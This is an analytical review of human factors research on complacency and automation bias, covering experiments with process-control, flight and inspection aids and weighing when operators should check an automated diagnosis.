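Schuler's own experiment shows that people do not always check too little. In it, 125 university students flew a simulated surveillance drone through 100 ten-second trials. In each trial, they could earn up to 10 points for keeping a drifting circle on a target and up to 5 for correctly reporting whether a human figure appeared in any of four images. An automated aid announced whether there was a threat. To check it, participants had to switch from the tracking display to the images, which always showed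 the truth. The share of alarms that were correct ranged from 18% to 67% across the five groups of 25.

On trials in which participants checked, they scored an average of 3.97 fewer points for tracking than on trials in which they did not. A correct report was worth at most 5 points, and there was no penalty for a wrong one. The sums for two of the groups show what this meant when an alarm sounded:

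| Response to an alarm | Expected points when 18% of alarms are right | Expected points when 67% of alarms are right |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without checking | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Ignore without checking | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Check | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Checking was never the best choice. Participants should have ignored every alarm in the three groups where most alarms were false, and accepted every alarm in the other two. Yet the groups checked an average of 63% to 85% of alarms in the first 25 trials, and 40% to 65% in the last 25. They also often checked when the aid reported no threat, although it was right at least 75% of the time in every group.

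The figure of 3.97 points may overstate the loss from checking, because participants who checked often may have been worse at tracking in the first place. But the true loss would have to be below about 2.3 points before checking alarms was worthwhile in any of the groups, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. A better excuse for checking is that nobody told participants how often the aid was right, so they had to work it out as they went along. They could do this without checking, however, because they received feedback on their accuracy after every trial. The fall in checking suggests that they were learning, but slowly.

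People do at least respond to reliability in the direction the rule predicts for fairly good aids. Schuler pooled earlier experiments in which participants had to do two tasks at once. For every 10-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were correct, the percentage that participants checked fell by about 5 points. For silences, the percentage checked fell by about 9 points for the same rise in correctness. These estimates come from only three articles for alarms and two for silences, so the direction is more trustworthy than the size.

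*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* seems to contradict Moray. It assigns costs to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, and participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that had a higher cost than that strategy. Under the simple rule, reliability always affects the value of a check, but it need not affect the decision to check. If a check takes little effort and a missed failure does serious harm, checking can be worthwhile at every level of reliability in the experiment. Moray's argument applies to automation reliable enough to bring p × d × L below c. Laboratory automation may not be that reliable, because it has to fail within a few hours for researchers to have something to study.

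### The dispute over rational neglect

Parasuraman and Manzey answered Moray in their 2010 review. They agreed that complacency must be judged by a standard that does not depend on the outcome, and pointed to the AutoCAMS studies by Bahner and colleagues, where the standard was a list of required parameters for each fault. Participants opened fewer parameters than required, so by this standard they were complacent, whether or not anything went wrong.

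This meets Moray's demand only in part. The task analysis behind the standard establishes which readings are sufficient to test a diagnosis, but not whether the test is worth making, because it includes no estimate of how often the aid fails, how serious a mistake would be or what else the operator could do with the time. In terms of the rule, it covers d but not p, L or c. An operator could check every fault incompletely and still be following the best strategy for the job as a whole.

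A rough calculation suggests that checking less could have been rational in AutoCAMS. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. If a wrong repair order added two minutes, including the wasted repair and the search for the true fault, even a check that always revealed the error would save an average of only 120 ÷ 19, or about six, seconds per fault. Participants took between 21 and 28 seconds on average to identify a fault with the aid, and checking probably took up much of that time. Someone who cared only about saving time would therefore have accepted every diagnosis at once. Participants received €70 regardless of how they performed, so they had no financial reason to be more careful.

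But participants did check, and completed more than nine tenths of the necessary steps, probably because the experimenters had warned them to check the aid's diagnoses. This warning is also the best defence of Parasuraman and Manzey's position. The experimenters had already decided that checking was worthwhile, so participants did not have to. Someone who skips a necessary reading after being told to check has done less than the task required, even if the reading was not worth the time.

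The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. The AutoCAMS participants were somewhat complacent if complacency means checking less than they were instructed to. But the studies do not show that participants checked less than a sensible person would after weighing the drawbacks of checking against the risks of not checking. To show that, researchers would have to give participants known payoffs, as Schuler did, and find that they still checked too little.

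Rational neglect is also harder to justify outside the laboratory, because operators rarely know p. A run of successes is weak evidence that an aid hardly ever fails. An aid that is wrong 15% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of getting 18 diagnoses right in a row. To rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence, an operator would need about 3,000 correct diagnoses in a row. In AutoCAMS, even an operator who does not check finds out about a wrong diagnosis, because the alarm stays red after the repair. Where mistakes do not come to light by themselves, an operator who stops checking no longer gets evidence of whether it was safe to stop. Some checks that are not worth making for the case at hand are therefore still worth making to learn how reliable the aid is.

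Whether skipping a check is rational also depends on whose time and losses the calculation includes. The check takes up the time of the operator at the tank, while the water company pays for a crew sent to the wrong place and the neighbours suffer if the street floods. If the operator weighs only their own time and trouble, L may be close to zero and skipping the check may be rational for them. The company still has good reason to require the check.

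## How unchecked data lead to omission and commission errors

An operator who occasionally checks the water tank's level and inflow while the alarm is silent can find a leak that the aid has missed. This quiet-phase sampling guards against omission errors. Once the aid has reported a blocked valve, the operator can check the same two readings to see whether the report is right. This diagnostic sampling guards against commission errors.

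Diagnostic sampling is easier to do well than sampling during a quiet phase. After an alarm, the operator knows when to look, the diagnosis narrows down where, and the job ends once the readings confirm or refute it. In a quiet phase, the operator has to decide when and where to look, and almost always finds nothing wrong. An operator who tests every diagnosis could still go half an hour without checking the tank.

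### An experiment with missed alarms

Bahner and colleagues measured both kinds of sampling in the same people to find out whether experiencing a failure of one function of an aid makes operators more careful about the other. Earlier work by the same group found that false diagnoses during training led people to check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to sample more information in quiet phases. The new experiment used missed alarms instead.

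The 24 students attended two four-hour sessions on different days. They learned to find faults by hand in the first and worked with the aid in the second. The experimenters excluded one student who did not follow the fault-finding procedure, leaving 23. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. They then practised on ten faults. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults, but its other eight diagnoses were correct. These students had to write down each fault they found, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each practice unit, so they could not overlook the aid's failures. For the other half, the aid announced and correctly diagnosed all ten faults.

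The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled 11 of them correctly, including the first nine. It stayed silent on the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Measure | Missed alarms in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute in quiet phases | 19.06 | 14.43 |
| Omission errors at the first silent fault | 18.2% | 80% |
| Omission errors at the second silent fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |
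| Relevant parameters opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Commission errors at the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The last two rows give the averages for all 23 participants because the groups hardly differed. Missed alarms in training made people look around more in quiet phases and notice the first silent fault far more often, but did not make them check diagnoses more thoroughly. By the second silent fault, the warning-only group had nearly caught up, presumably because the first had given them the experience they lacked.

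These percentages come from very few people. In the group that had met missed alarms, 18.2% is two people out of 11. The figures for the other group fit eight out of ten at the first silent fault and two out of nine at the second. That group should have had 12 members, and Bahner and colleagues do not explain who is missing. The gap at the first silent fault is wide enough to hold despite these problems. If both missing people had noticed the fault, the error rate would still have been 67%. The difference in readings per minute is less certain because it was only just statistically significant.

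The commission errors are also a weak test of the training. By the time the false diagnosis appeared, the warning-only group had also experienced two missed alarms, so the two groups' experience no longer differed much. The better comparison is the checking of the first nine diagnoses, when only one group had ever seen the aid fail, and the groups did not differ reliably there either.

### Incomplete checks and the false diagnosis

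When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 17 of the 23 participants followed it and sent the wrong repair order. On the first nine faults, which the aid had diagnosed correctly, these 17 had opened an average of 49% of the relevant parameters, while the six who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89%.

A gap of 40 percentage points in checking can produce an even larger gap in the chance of seeing an error. Suppose that two readings are needed together to expose a false diagnosis, and that people skip readings at random. Someone who opens 89% of the readings will see both crucial ones 79% of the time (0.89 × 0.89), while someone who opens 49% will see both only 24% of the time. People do not really skip readings at random, but the calculation shows why checking half the readings gives much less than half the protection.

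Students who understood the plant better may have both checked more thoroughly and recognised a false diagnosis more easily, which could also explain the link between habits and errors. Bahner and colleagues therefore looked at what people did immediately before the error. About 80% of those who followed the false diagnosis, or roughly 14 of the 17, had not opened all the readings needed to prove the aid wrong, however well they understood the plant. The other three or so had opened all the necessary readings and still accepted the diagnosis, so unchecked readings cannot explain their errors.

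The 80% would be more informative if Bahner and colleagues had also given the figure for the six who caught the error. If some of them had also skipped readings, an incomplete check did not always lead to a commission error. But the difference in earlier checking also links skipped readings to commission errors, and it is large even for such a small sample. Together, the two findings are good evidence that commission errors in this experiment came mainly from skipping readings.

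### A fire warning for the less damaged engine

Careful and careless people may also differ in other ways, so a better test than comparing them is to vary the aid and see whether people gather less information. Mosier, Palmer and Degani did this in *Electronic Checklists* (1992) with airline crews in a flight simulator, during a simulated emergency in which the most convenient source of advice indicated the wrong engine.

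Mosier later described the emergency in detail. Before taxiing, the crew hear that birds have been sighted at the far end of the runway. As the aircraft begins to climb, the fire handle for the left engine lights up briefly and goes out. The message "ENGINE FIRE" appears, and an electronic checklist opens automatically with the steps for a fire in engine 1, including shutting it down. But the engine readings on the centre panel show that engine 1 deteriorates for a few moments and then recovers, while engine 2 is getting worse fast and is probably more badly damaged. No electronic aid draws attention to engine 2.

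A crew makes a commission error if it follows the checklist and shuts down engine 1, which leaves it flying on the worse engine. It makes an omission error if it fails to respond to engine 2 because no warning alerted it to the trouble there. The readings that would prevent both errors are on the same panel, but a crew that checks only the diagnosis could look at just the engine 1 readings. Those are enough to cast doubt on the fire warning, but the crew would still miss the trouble with engine 2, which the warning does not cover.

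*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that 25% of crews with a traditional paper checklist shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose checklist sensed the aircraft's state automatically. Mosier and colleagues concluded that more automatic checklists discourage crews from gathering information, because they encourage crews to rely on the checklist's display of the system's state instead of looking at the system. They concluded that carrying out the steps from memory also discourages crews from gathering information. A memorised drill lets people act without consulting the instruments, so they can miss information even when they have no computer to trust.

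The percentages probably come from only a few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a NASA simulation with 12 crews from one airline that compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones. One electronic checklist required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, and the other marked items complete automatically. If the engine emergency involved the same 12 crews in three equal groups, 25% and 75% are one and three crews out of four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The result is more useful as an example of how an aid can draw attention away from the raw data than as an estimate of how often this happens.

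### Why counting looks does not predict omission errors

In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the evidence linking omission errors to sampling is much weaker. The group that had experienced missed alarms sampled more information and missed fewer silent faults, which suggests that the extra sampling helped. But individual participants who noticed the first silent fault did not differ reliably from those who missed it in either quiet-phase or diagnostic sampling.

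This null result does not prove that sampling more readings is useless. Among the people counted at the first silent fault, nine of the 11 whose training included missed alarms noticed it, compared with two of the 10 in the other group. If each person had sampled at exactly their group's average rate, those who noticed the fault would have opened about 18 readings per minute on average, and those who missed it about 15. The difference between the two training groups was nearly five readings per minute and only just reached statistical significance, so a difference of three would probably have gone undetected in a sample this small.

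The timing of the measurement also made a link harder to find. The researchers counted readings in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, but to notice the tenth fault, a participant had to look at the right reading after that fault had begun. For the commission errors, the researchers could examine the actual check that had failed.

A more basic difficulty is that there is no standard for quiet phases. The researchers weighted every reading equally, so opening one reading five times counted as much as opening five different ones. But the plant's history graph shows how several values have changed over the past four minutes, so one look at it might reveal more than a dozen looks at separate flow meters.

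A standard would have to start from how fast faults develop. Suppose a leak brings the tank to a critical level two minutes after the first visible sign of trouble. An operator who reads the level at least every two minutes will always see the leak in time, while one who reads it every five minutes has a 40% chance of doing so. Reading the inflow twenty times a minute does not help if the leak leaves the inflow unchanged. Researchers could draw up a schedule of readings for each possible fault and score people against it, as they do for diagnoses.

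Eight out of ten in the warning-only group missed the first silent fault, but the counts show that they had not stopped looking at the plant. Even this group opened a reading about every four seconds on average in quiet phases before the earlier faults. Either they were opening readings that did not show the fault, or they saw something odd and failed to act on it.

Eye tracking can show whether people look at the place where a problem appears. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of a future system in which pilots share decisions with controllers. The controllers used an aid that predicts conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close to each other. They performed better with the aid while it worked reliably. When it failed to point out a particular conflict, they detected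 that conflict less well than when they worked without the aid. The controllers who missed the conflict had also fixated on the radar display less often with the aid than without it.

This is better evidence that looking too little leads to omission errors, because the controllers could have seen the conflict on the radar display, and because they were professionals rather than students. But it doesn't show why they looked at the radar less. Some may have been content to leave the search to the aid, and others may have been busy reading what the aid displayed. Fewer fixations on the whole radar display also don't prove that a controller never looked at the two aircraft concerned.

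### Whether the two errors go together

Bahner and colleagues concluded that omission and commission errors are independent. People who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other. Those who followed the false diagnosis had also sampled as much in quiet phases as those who caught it, and the two kinds of sampling showed no link.

However, their experiment had little chance of finding a link between the two types of error. Each participant had two chances to make an omission error but only one to make a commission error, and only six people avoided the commission error. If all six were among the 21 people counted at the first silent fault, where ten made an omission error, all of them would have had to notice that fault for a simple comparison of the two outcomes to be statistically significant.

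In Skitka's 1999 flight task, each student had six chances to make an omission error and six to make a commission error. The belief that the aid let them off-load responsibility correlated moderately with both kinds of error, which suggests a shared cause. But Skitka did not report the correlation between the two kinds of error, and two things that correlate only moderately with a third need not correlate with each other.

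The evidence better supports a more limited kind of independence, in which something that reduces one error can leave the other unchanged. Training with missed alarms reduced omission errors at the first silent fault without improving diagnostic sampling. In another of Skitka's experiments, instructions given before the task reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Some students learned that people with automated aids tend to make both errors, and that they could prevent them by watching the instruments even without a prompt and by verifying every instruction. These students made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 among students who had heard only that they could check the aid.

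A likely reason is that each message reminds operators to follow the instruction to verify, while nothing reminds them when the aid gives no message. If so, an organisation that trains operators to test every diagnosis should not assume that they will also watch the plant more closely between alarms.

### Omission errors without complacency

Operators can also fail to respond to a silent fault for reasons that have little to do with complacency. Alberdi and colleagues set out three possible causes of missed problems with alerting tools, drawing mainly on their work with mammogram readers:

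- Reduced search: the operator does not examine all the raw data.
- A raised diagnostic threshold: the operator sees a warning sign but wants stronger evidence than usual before acting without a prompt.
- Explicit diagnostic misuse: the operator gives the tool more weight than its designers intended. A reader might decide to recall a patient for tests, for example, and then drop the decision because the tool has marked nothing.

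They offer these as conjectures and do not estimate how common each one is. But the distinction matters when inferring complacency from an omission error, because only reduced search involves looking at too little, and an operator with a raised threshold may have looked at everything.

Raising the threshold can even be rational. Suppose that the tank's level sometimes dips slightly, and that half of these dips come from a real fault. Without an aid, the operator sends someone to look every time. With an aid, an alarm announces 95% of the real faults but stays silent for 90% of the harmless dips. In 200 dips, 100 of them real faults, the aid is silent for five real faults and 90 harmless dips, so only about 5% of the dips without an alarm are real faults. An operator who has learned this will sensibly send someone only when the alarm sounds. That cuts the number of trips from 200 to 105, but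 the operator misses five faults that they would have caught without the aid.

Alberdi and colleagues call this normative reliance, since the operator draws a correct conclusion from the absence of an alert. The operator may still miss fewer faults overall with the aid than without it, if the aid also flags faults that leave no visible dip. The harm is limited to faults that the aid misses and the operator would have recognised without it.

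A raised threshold could also help explain the results in AutoCAMS. A participant might open the right reading, see it drifting and wait for the alarm to confirm that something was wrong. If the value crossed its outer boundary first, the researchers recorded an omission error, even though the participant had sampled as much information as someone who reacted at once. Click counts cannot distinguish the two, so the researchers would have had to ask participants what they had seen, as later experiments did for false diagnoses.

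Reduced search is not necessarily a sign of complacency either. To make a tool miss fewer real problems, designers usually let it raise more false alarms. Operators spend time examining each false alarm, so those who are short of time search less of the remaining data. Alberdi and colleagues stress that this can happen even to operators who do not trust the tool at all. They also mention the opposite case, in which people leave part of the work to a tool just because it is there, as members of a group work less hard when others share the task.

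The behavioural definition of complacency covers reduced search whatever its cause, so this disagreement is partly about words. But the choice of remedy depends on the cause. Suppose a hospital wants to stop readers from skipping parts of a mammogram, so it requires them to record a provisional decision before they see the tool's prompts. This may restore the search if readers were leaving it to the tool, but Alberdi and colleagues warn that the extra step can make matters worse for readers who were already short of time. It may also fail to lower a raised threshold for recall, because a reader can examine the whole image, notice a doubtful spot and still record "no recall", expecting the tool to mark anything serious.

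## Why operators miss contradictions in data they have checked

In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 17 people followed the false diagnosis, and about three of them had opened every reading they needed to refute it. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, most of the people who made this error had opened all the readings they needed.

When the aid finally misdiagnosed a fault, 18 of the 42 participants who had it followed the false diagnosis. Six of them had the simplest version, seven had the version that also listed actions, and five had the most automated one, differences that could easily arise by chance. Seven of the 18 had left at least one necessary parameter unchecked. The other 11 had opened them all, so everything that contradicted the aid had appeared on their screens.

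Those who caught the error and those who missed it did not differ reliably in the share of necessary parameters they opened. Manzey and colleagues do not report how many of the 24 who caught it had checked completely, but even if all of them had, 11 of 35 complete checks (31%) would have ended in a commission error.

### Time spent on each reading

While the aid was right, people who later missed its error spent as long on each parameter as those who caught it. When the aid was wrong, the time per parameter rose sharply among those who caught the error and stayed the same among those who missed it. Manzey and colleagues infer that the people who caught the error noticed the mismatch and spent the extra time evaluating it. They suggest that the others kept doing the checks they had learned in training but no longer paid attention to the results.

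The extra time is probably a result of noticing the contradiction, so it does not explain why some participants noticed and others did not. Some of that time may also have been spent on diagnosis rather than reading, because participants who rejected the automated diagnosis had to work out the true fault before sending a repair order.

It is more informative that those who missed the error took no extra time on average. Someone who saw that the nitrogen flow contradicted the aid would probably hesitate while deciding which to believe. However, the average covers all 18 people who followed the aid, including the seven who had not checked everything. It does not show directly how the 11 with complete checks behaved, and one or two of them could have seen the contradiction and quickly dismissed it. Manzey and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive and ran the second experiment to find out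 what people knew when they followed the aid despite complete checks.

### What participants could report

All 88 participants in the second experiment used the most automated aid, and half of them had already seen it fail once. Eleven participants followed the aid's false diagnosis at the end of the session, just before the recall questions.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
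| Participants with an aid | 42 | 88 |
| Caught the false diagnosis | 24 | 77 |
| Followed it after an incomplete check | 7 | 6 |
| Followed it after a complete check | 11 | 5 |
| Of these, could not correctly report what they had seen | not asked | 4 |
| Of these, knew about the contradiction | not asked | 1 |

Three of the four who gave incorrect reports said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two parameters, although he had opened both, according to the click log. Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that these four had checked the data with little or no attention.

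Only four of the 77 participants who caught the error had a comparable recall problem, compared with four of the five who missed it. If recall were unrelated to catching the error, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance in only about two of every 10,000 experiments. The two counts cover slightly different problems, however, because the four among the 77 did not recall all the necessary parameters they had opened, while three of the other four remembered opening the nitrogen flow but gave the wrong value for it.

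Noticing the contradiction may itself have improved recall. A flow that is far too low is surprising, and someone who has just rejected a diagnosis because of it has good reason to remember it. The 77 may therefore have read the display no more carefully than the others until they noticed the contradiction.

### Inattention and its rivals

A standard nitrogen flow is what the participants would have seen if the aid had been right. Their answers therefore fit more than one account of what happened between the click and the question:

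| Explanation | What happened | Likely answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | The operator opened the reading but did not take in the value | "I don't know", or a guess based on the diagnosis |
| Expectation | The operator looked at a low flow and saw the standard flow that the diagnosis implied | A standard flow, stated with confidence |
| Poor comprehension | The operator read the low flow correctly but did not realise that it ruled out the diagnosis | A low flow |
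| Rebuilt memory | The operator read the low flow correctly, accepted the diagnosis and later remembered a flow that fitted it | A standard flow |
| Discounting | The operator knew that the low flow contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway | A low flow, and that it contradicted the aid |

Poor comprehension does not explain why three participants reported a standard flow, because someone who did not understand what a low flow meant should still have remembered that it was low. It may better explain the fourth participant's case, since that person could have read both values without realising that the relation between them mattered.

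In the first experiment nobody asked participants what they had seen, so the evidence against poor comprehension is indirect. Of the 14 participants who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. At that rate, about three of the 42 aided participants would have got it wrong without any advice. A more cautious estimate is six to eight, because in their first block, before they had the aid, the aided groups' first repair order was wrong for 14% to 19% of faults. Even that estimate leaves at least ten of the 18 errors unexplained by poor comprehension. The aided participants had not forgotten how to diagnose faults by the end, either. In a final block without the aid, they were no less accurate than at the start, and they were faster.

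Manzey and colleagues also thought it unlikely that participants had interpreted the data in the aid's favour, because the participants were well trained and the readings unmistakably contradicted the aid. They made this argument about the first experiment, and the second makes it less convincing. In the second, three people gave the value that the false diagnosis implied, as they would have if they had seen what they expected to see. However, someone who had paid no attention could have guessed the same value.

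A false memory could also have produced that answer. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios that gave them opportunities to make omission and commission errors. When the pilots later described how they had reached their decisions, some "remembered" expected cues that had not been there. For example, a pilot who believed an engine was on fire might recall a high temperature that never appeared on the instruments.

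Mosier and colleagues found this in trained pilots, so inexperience alone cannot explain such memories. Their finding also makes it harder to draw conclusions from the AutoCAMS answers. Inattention alone can explain a failure to report a cue that was present, but not a definite memory of one that was absent. The pilots must have supplied the missing cue themselves, either during the flight or when they described it. The three AutoCAMS participants may likewise have supplied a standard flow. If they did so only after deciding, they could have known about the contradiction when they accepted the diagnosis but discounted it, and the researchers would have mistaken this for inattention.

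Forgetting is a less likely explanation because the simulation stopped at the moment of decision, which left participants little time to forget a contradiction they had just considered. But recall tested after a decision cannot rule it out, because everyone questioned has already committed to a diagnosis.

Researchers could stop some participants just after they open the nitrogen flow reading, before they accept or reject the diagnosis, and ask what it showed. Those who reported a low flow must have taken it in. Any who reported a standard flow could not have changed their memory to fit a decision, because they would not have made one yet. To separate inattention from expectation, the researchers could also ask about something the diagnosis does not imply, such as the last digit of the reading. Someone who had studied the number but misjudged its size would be more likely to know that digit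 than someone who had barely looked.

The distinction matters for display design. Showing operators the readings before the diagnosis might help if they see what the diagnosis leads them to expect, but if they have stopped paying attention, they might ignore the readings in either order.

### Looking in the right place

Two studies that Manzey and colleagues cite suggest that the problem is not confined to their own simulation. In one of them, Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) superimposed the display of an automated task on one that participants were already watching. Participants still missed the automation's failures, even though they did not have to look elsewhere to monitor it. Looking in the right place was not enough, though the superimposed display may have added to the difficulty, because people can follow one of two overlapping images and ignore the other.

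The other is the simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) of pilots' errors about the flight mode. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) report in *Lean back or lean in?* that most of the pilots scanned the mode indicator without noticing that the active mode was wrong for that stage of the flight. Sarter and colleagues concluded that the pilots had not processed the mode changes thoroughly enough to understand how the aircraft would behave. A pilot could therefore read the name of the mode correctly and still miss the problem, because the error lies in the mismatch between the mode and the stage of the flight.

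A normal inflow to the water tank is also not alarming in itself. It matters only because it contradicts the aid's report of a blocked valve. An operator who reads "normal" with some relief and moves on has read the meter correctly, but to catch the error they have to compare the reading with what the diagnosis implies.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek and colleagues studied whether people make less effort when they share an inspection task with a robot. They had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects in red, and they had to find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. The researchers had prepared the marks in advance, and the robot inspected nothing.

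The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they searched. Cymek and colleagues chose this method over eye tracking partly so that participants would not feel watched. The 96 defects were divided equally among four blocks. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks and missed five of the 24 in the last.

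The two groups searched in much the same way. On average, they uncovered between 87.5% and 92% of each board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per picture in the first block to about 11 in the last two. But participants who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of the five critical defects, while those who worked after the robot found 3.30. Both groups said afterwards that they had put a lot of effort into searching and felt responsible for it.

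Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot still carried out the search but paid less attention to what they uncovered. This resembles the AutoCAMS findings, except that here the automation did not report a defect, so people made an omission error. If less attentive processing is the cause, it can lead to both omission and commission errors.

But the averages don't rule out other explanations. Participants who received marked boards may have spent much of their time checking the red marks and looked only briefly at the rest. They would then have uncovered the same area in the same total time but spent less time on the unmarked defects. Cymek and colleagues report the time per picture, not the time spent at each missed defect. Their statistical comparisons of area and time also cover only the first three blocks, before the robot had missed any defects.

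Participants may also have seen a defect and decided not to mark it. After 240 pictures on which the robot had marked every defect, they could reasonably assume that a faint scratch without a mark was harmless. This would be the raised diagnostic threshold that Alberdi and colleagues describe, and paying more attention would not lower it. Asking participants about the boards they had just searched might have shown whether they had noticed the scratch.

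The difference between the groups is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests. That value fits only a one-sided test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. Cymek and colleagues predicted the direction in advance, so the test is defensible, but a two-sided test would give a p-value just above the usual limit of 0.05. They recommend repeating the experiment with more participants and measuring mental effort directly, for example from brain activity.

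### When operators know about the contradiction

Only one of the 11 people who followed the aid in the second AutoCAMS experiment clearly discounted the evidence. He had opened all the necessary parameters and could describe the contradiction, but he could not give a clear reason for siding with the aid.

Skitka tested discounting more directly by making the contradiction impossible to overlook. Seventy students read a story in which they were flying a twin-engine airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down. According to the gauges, engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The experimenters checked that the students understood what each source recommended, then asked them to choose an engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story. The versions differed in the reliability of the computer and the gauges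 and in the distance to the nearest airport.

Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group favoured neither. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference. In a similar story about a car with an overheating engine, 69 other students averaged −0.01.

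An average near zero could hide two opposite biases, and individual scores in the airliner story did cluster around +0.33 and −0.33. These clusters do not show that anyone ignored better evidence, though Skitka took them as a sign that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 versions, the gauges in another six, and the two were equally reliable in the remaining six. A student who always followed the more reliable source and chose the computer in ties would score (6 − 6 + 6) ÷ 18 = 0.33, and one who chose the gauges in ties would score −0.33. Other patterns of choice could also produce these scores.

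Skitka concluded that people in the earlier flight task had probably followed wrong instructions because they failed to check the gauges, not because they discounted the readings. But the stories tested only these two explanations. The results are just as consistent with people looking at a gauge without taking in the reading, because the stories spelled out the contradiction for the students. The students also had exact reliability figures and no other work to do. An operator who has to guess how far to trust a meter while an alarm is sounding might discount it more readily.

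Discounting a contradiction can even be reasonable at first. Suppose the aid at the water tank is wrong in 5% of its diagnoses and the operator misreads the flow meter 10% of the time. For simplicity, assume that a misreading always creates a contradiction when the aid is right and always hides one when the aid is wrong. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, 950 are right, and the operator sees a false contradiction in 95 of them. The other 50 are wrong, and the operator sees the contradiction in 45. So only 45 of the 140 apparent contradictions, or 32%, are real, and an operator who has to decide after a single look should side with the aid.

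The operator can usually look again, however. If a second misreading is as likely as the first and independent of it, about 10 of the 95 false contradictions will remain after a second look, compared with about 40 of the 45 real ones. If a contradiction remains, the chance that the aid is wrong is about 81%. An operator who sees a conflict and follows the aid without looking again saves a few seconds but loses most of the protection that the meter offers. Second looks may explain part of the extra time that participants in the first AutoCAMS experiment took when they caught the aid's error.

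### The detection chain

To catch a wrong diagnosis, the operator has to open a reading that contradicts it, take in the reading and recognise the contradiction, and then act on it. The chance of catching the error is the product of three probabilities:

P(caught) = P(sampled) × P(registered, if sampled) × P(acted on, if registered).

Suppose the aid at the tank reports a blocked valve 1,000 times when the fault is a leak. The operator opens the flow meter 90% of the time, notices the contradiction in 80% of those cases, and acts on 95% of the contradictions they notice.

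| Step | Chance of success | Wrong diagnoses still on course to be caught | Errors at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 0.90 | 900 | 100 |
| Registered | 0.80 | 720 | 180 |
| Acted on | 0.95 | 684 | 36 |

The operator catches 68% of the wrong diagnoses, although a click log would show a checking rate of 90%. Most of the errors come from readings that the operator opened but did not take in.

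Now suppose the company requires the operator to open the flow meter before confirming any diagnosis. P(sampled) rises to 1, and if nothing else changes, the operator catches 76% of errors. But people who open a reading only because the software requires it may look at it less carefully. If P(registered) falls below 0.72, the operator will catch fewer errors than before the rule, even though the log shows that they opened the meter every time.

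The AutoCAMS results give rough estimates of the real values. In the second experiment, six of the 88 participants went wrong after an incomplete check. Of the other 82, 78 registered the contradiction, and 77 of those acted on it. That gives about 93% for sampling, 95% for registering and 99% for acting. In the first experiment, 35 of the 42 aided participants got past the sampling step and 24 of those caught the error, so the chance of both registering and acting was 69%. That experiment had no recall questions, so the 69% cannot be divided between the two steps.

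These estimates count every error after an incomplete check as a failure of sampling. Some of those people may have opened the crucial reading and overlooked it. If so, the estimates overstate how often people failed to sample the reading and understate how often they failed to register it.

Operators who caught the error also count as having sampled enough, even if they did not open every necessary parameter. This is deliberate, because refuting a diagnosis often takes fewer readings than confirming it. Confirming a blocked valve takes both the level and the inflow, but a normal inflow is enough to show that the valve is not blocked. If the diagnosis is a blocked valve and the true fault is a leak, an operator can catch the error by opening only the flow meter. Opening only the level is not enough, because the level falls with either fault.

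How much partial sampling reduces the chance of catching an error depends on how the evidence is spread over the readings. Suppose the operator opens and takes in any given reading 72% of the time, independently of the others. If either of two readings would expose the error, the chance of taking in at least one is 1 − 0.28², or about 92%. If the error shows only in the relation between the two, the operator has to take in both, and the chance falls to 0.72², or about 52%. The operator then has to put the two values together. The fourth participant in the second experiment, who had opened both parameters but could not say how they related, may have failed at this step.

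## How an aid's successes and failures change checking

An operator who has seen the aid at the water tank name the right fault fifty times will probably treat its next diagnosis differently from an operator who sent a crew to the wrong valve last week after following its advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, includes this history in its model. The model explains complacency and most automation bias by where the operator's attention goes, and treats current checking as partly a result of how earlier checks, and skipped checks, turned out.

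### From a tendency to an error

The model starts with what Parasuraman and Manzey call complacency potential, an operator's tendency to pay less attention to a particular system. This tendency depends partly on the system, especially how reliable it has been and how much of the work it does. It also depends on the operator, including their attitude to technology and their confidence that they could do the job unaided. An operator who readily relies on the aid at the tank may be reluctant to rely on a new navigation system in the repair van.

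The tendency reduces attention mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's time. The operator may then open fewer readings, or open them all but take in less of what they show. An operator with nothing else to do may still read the level and the inflow, however much they trust the aid.

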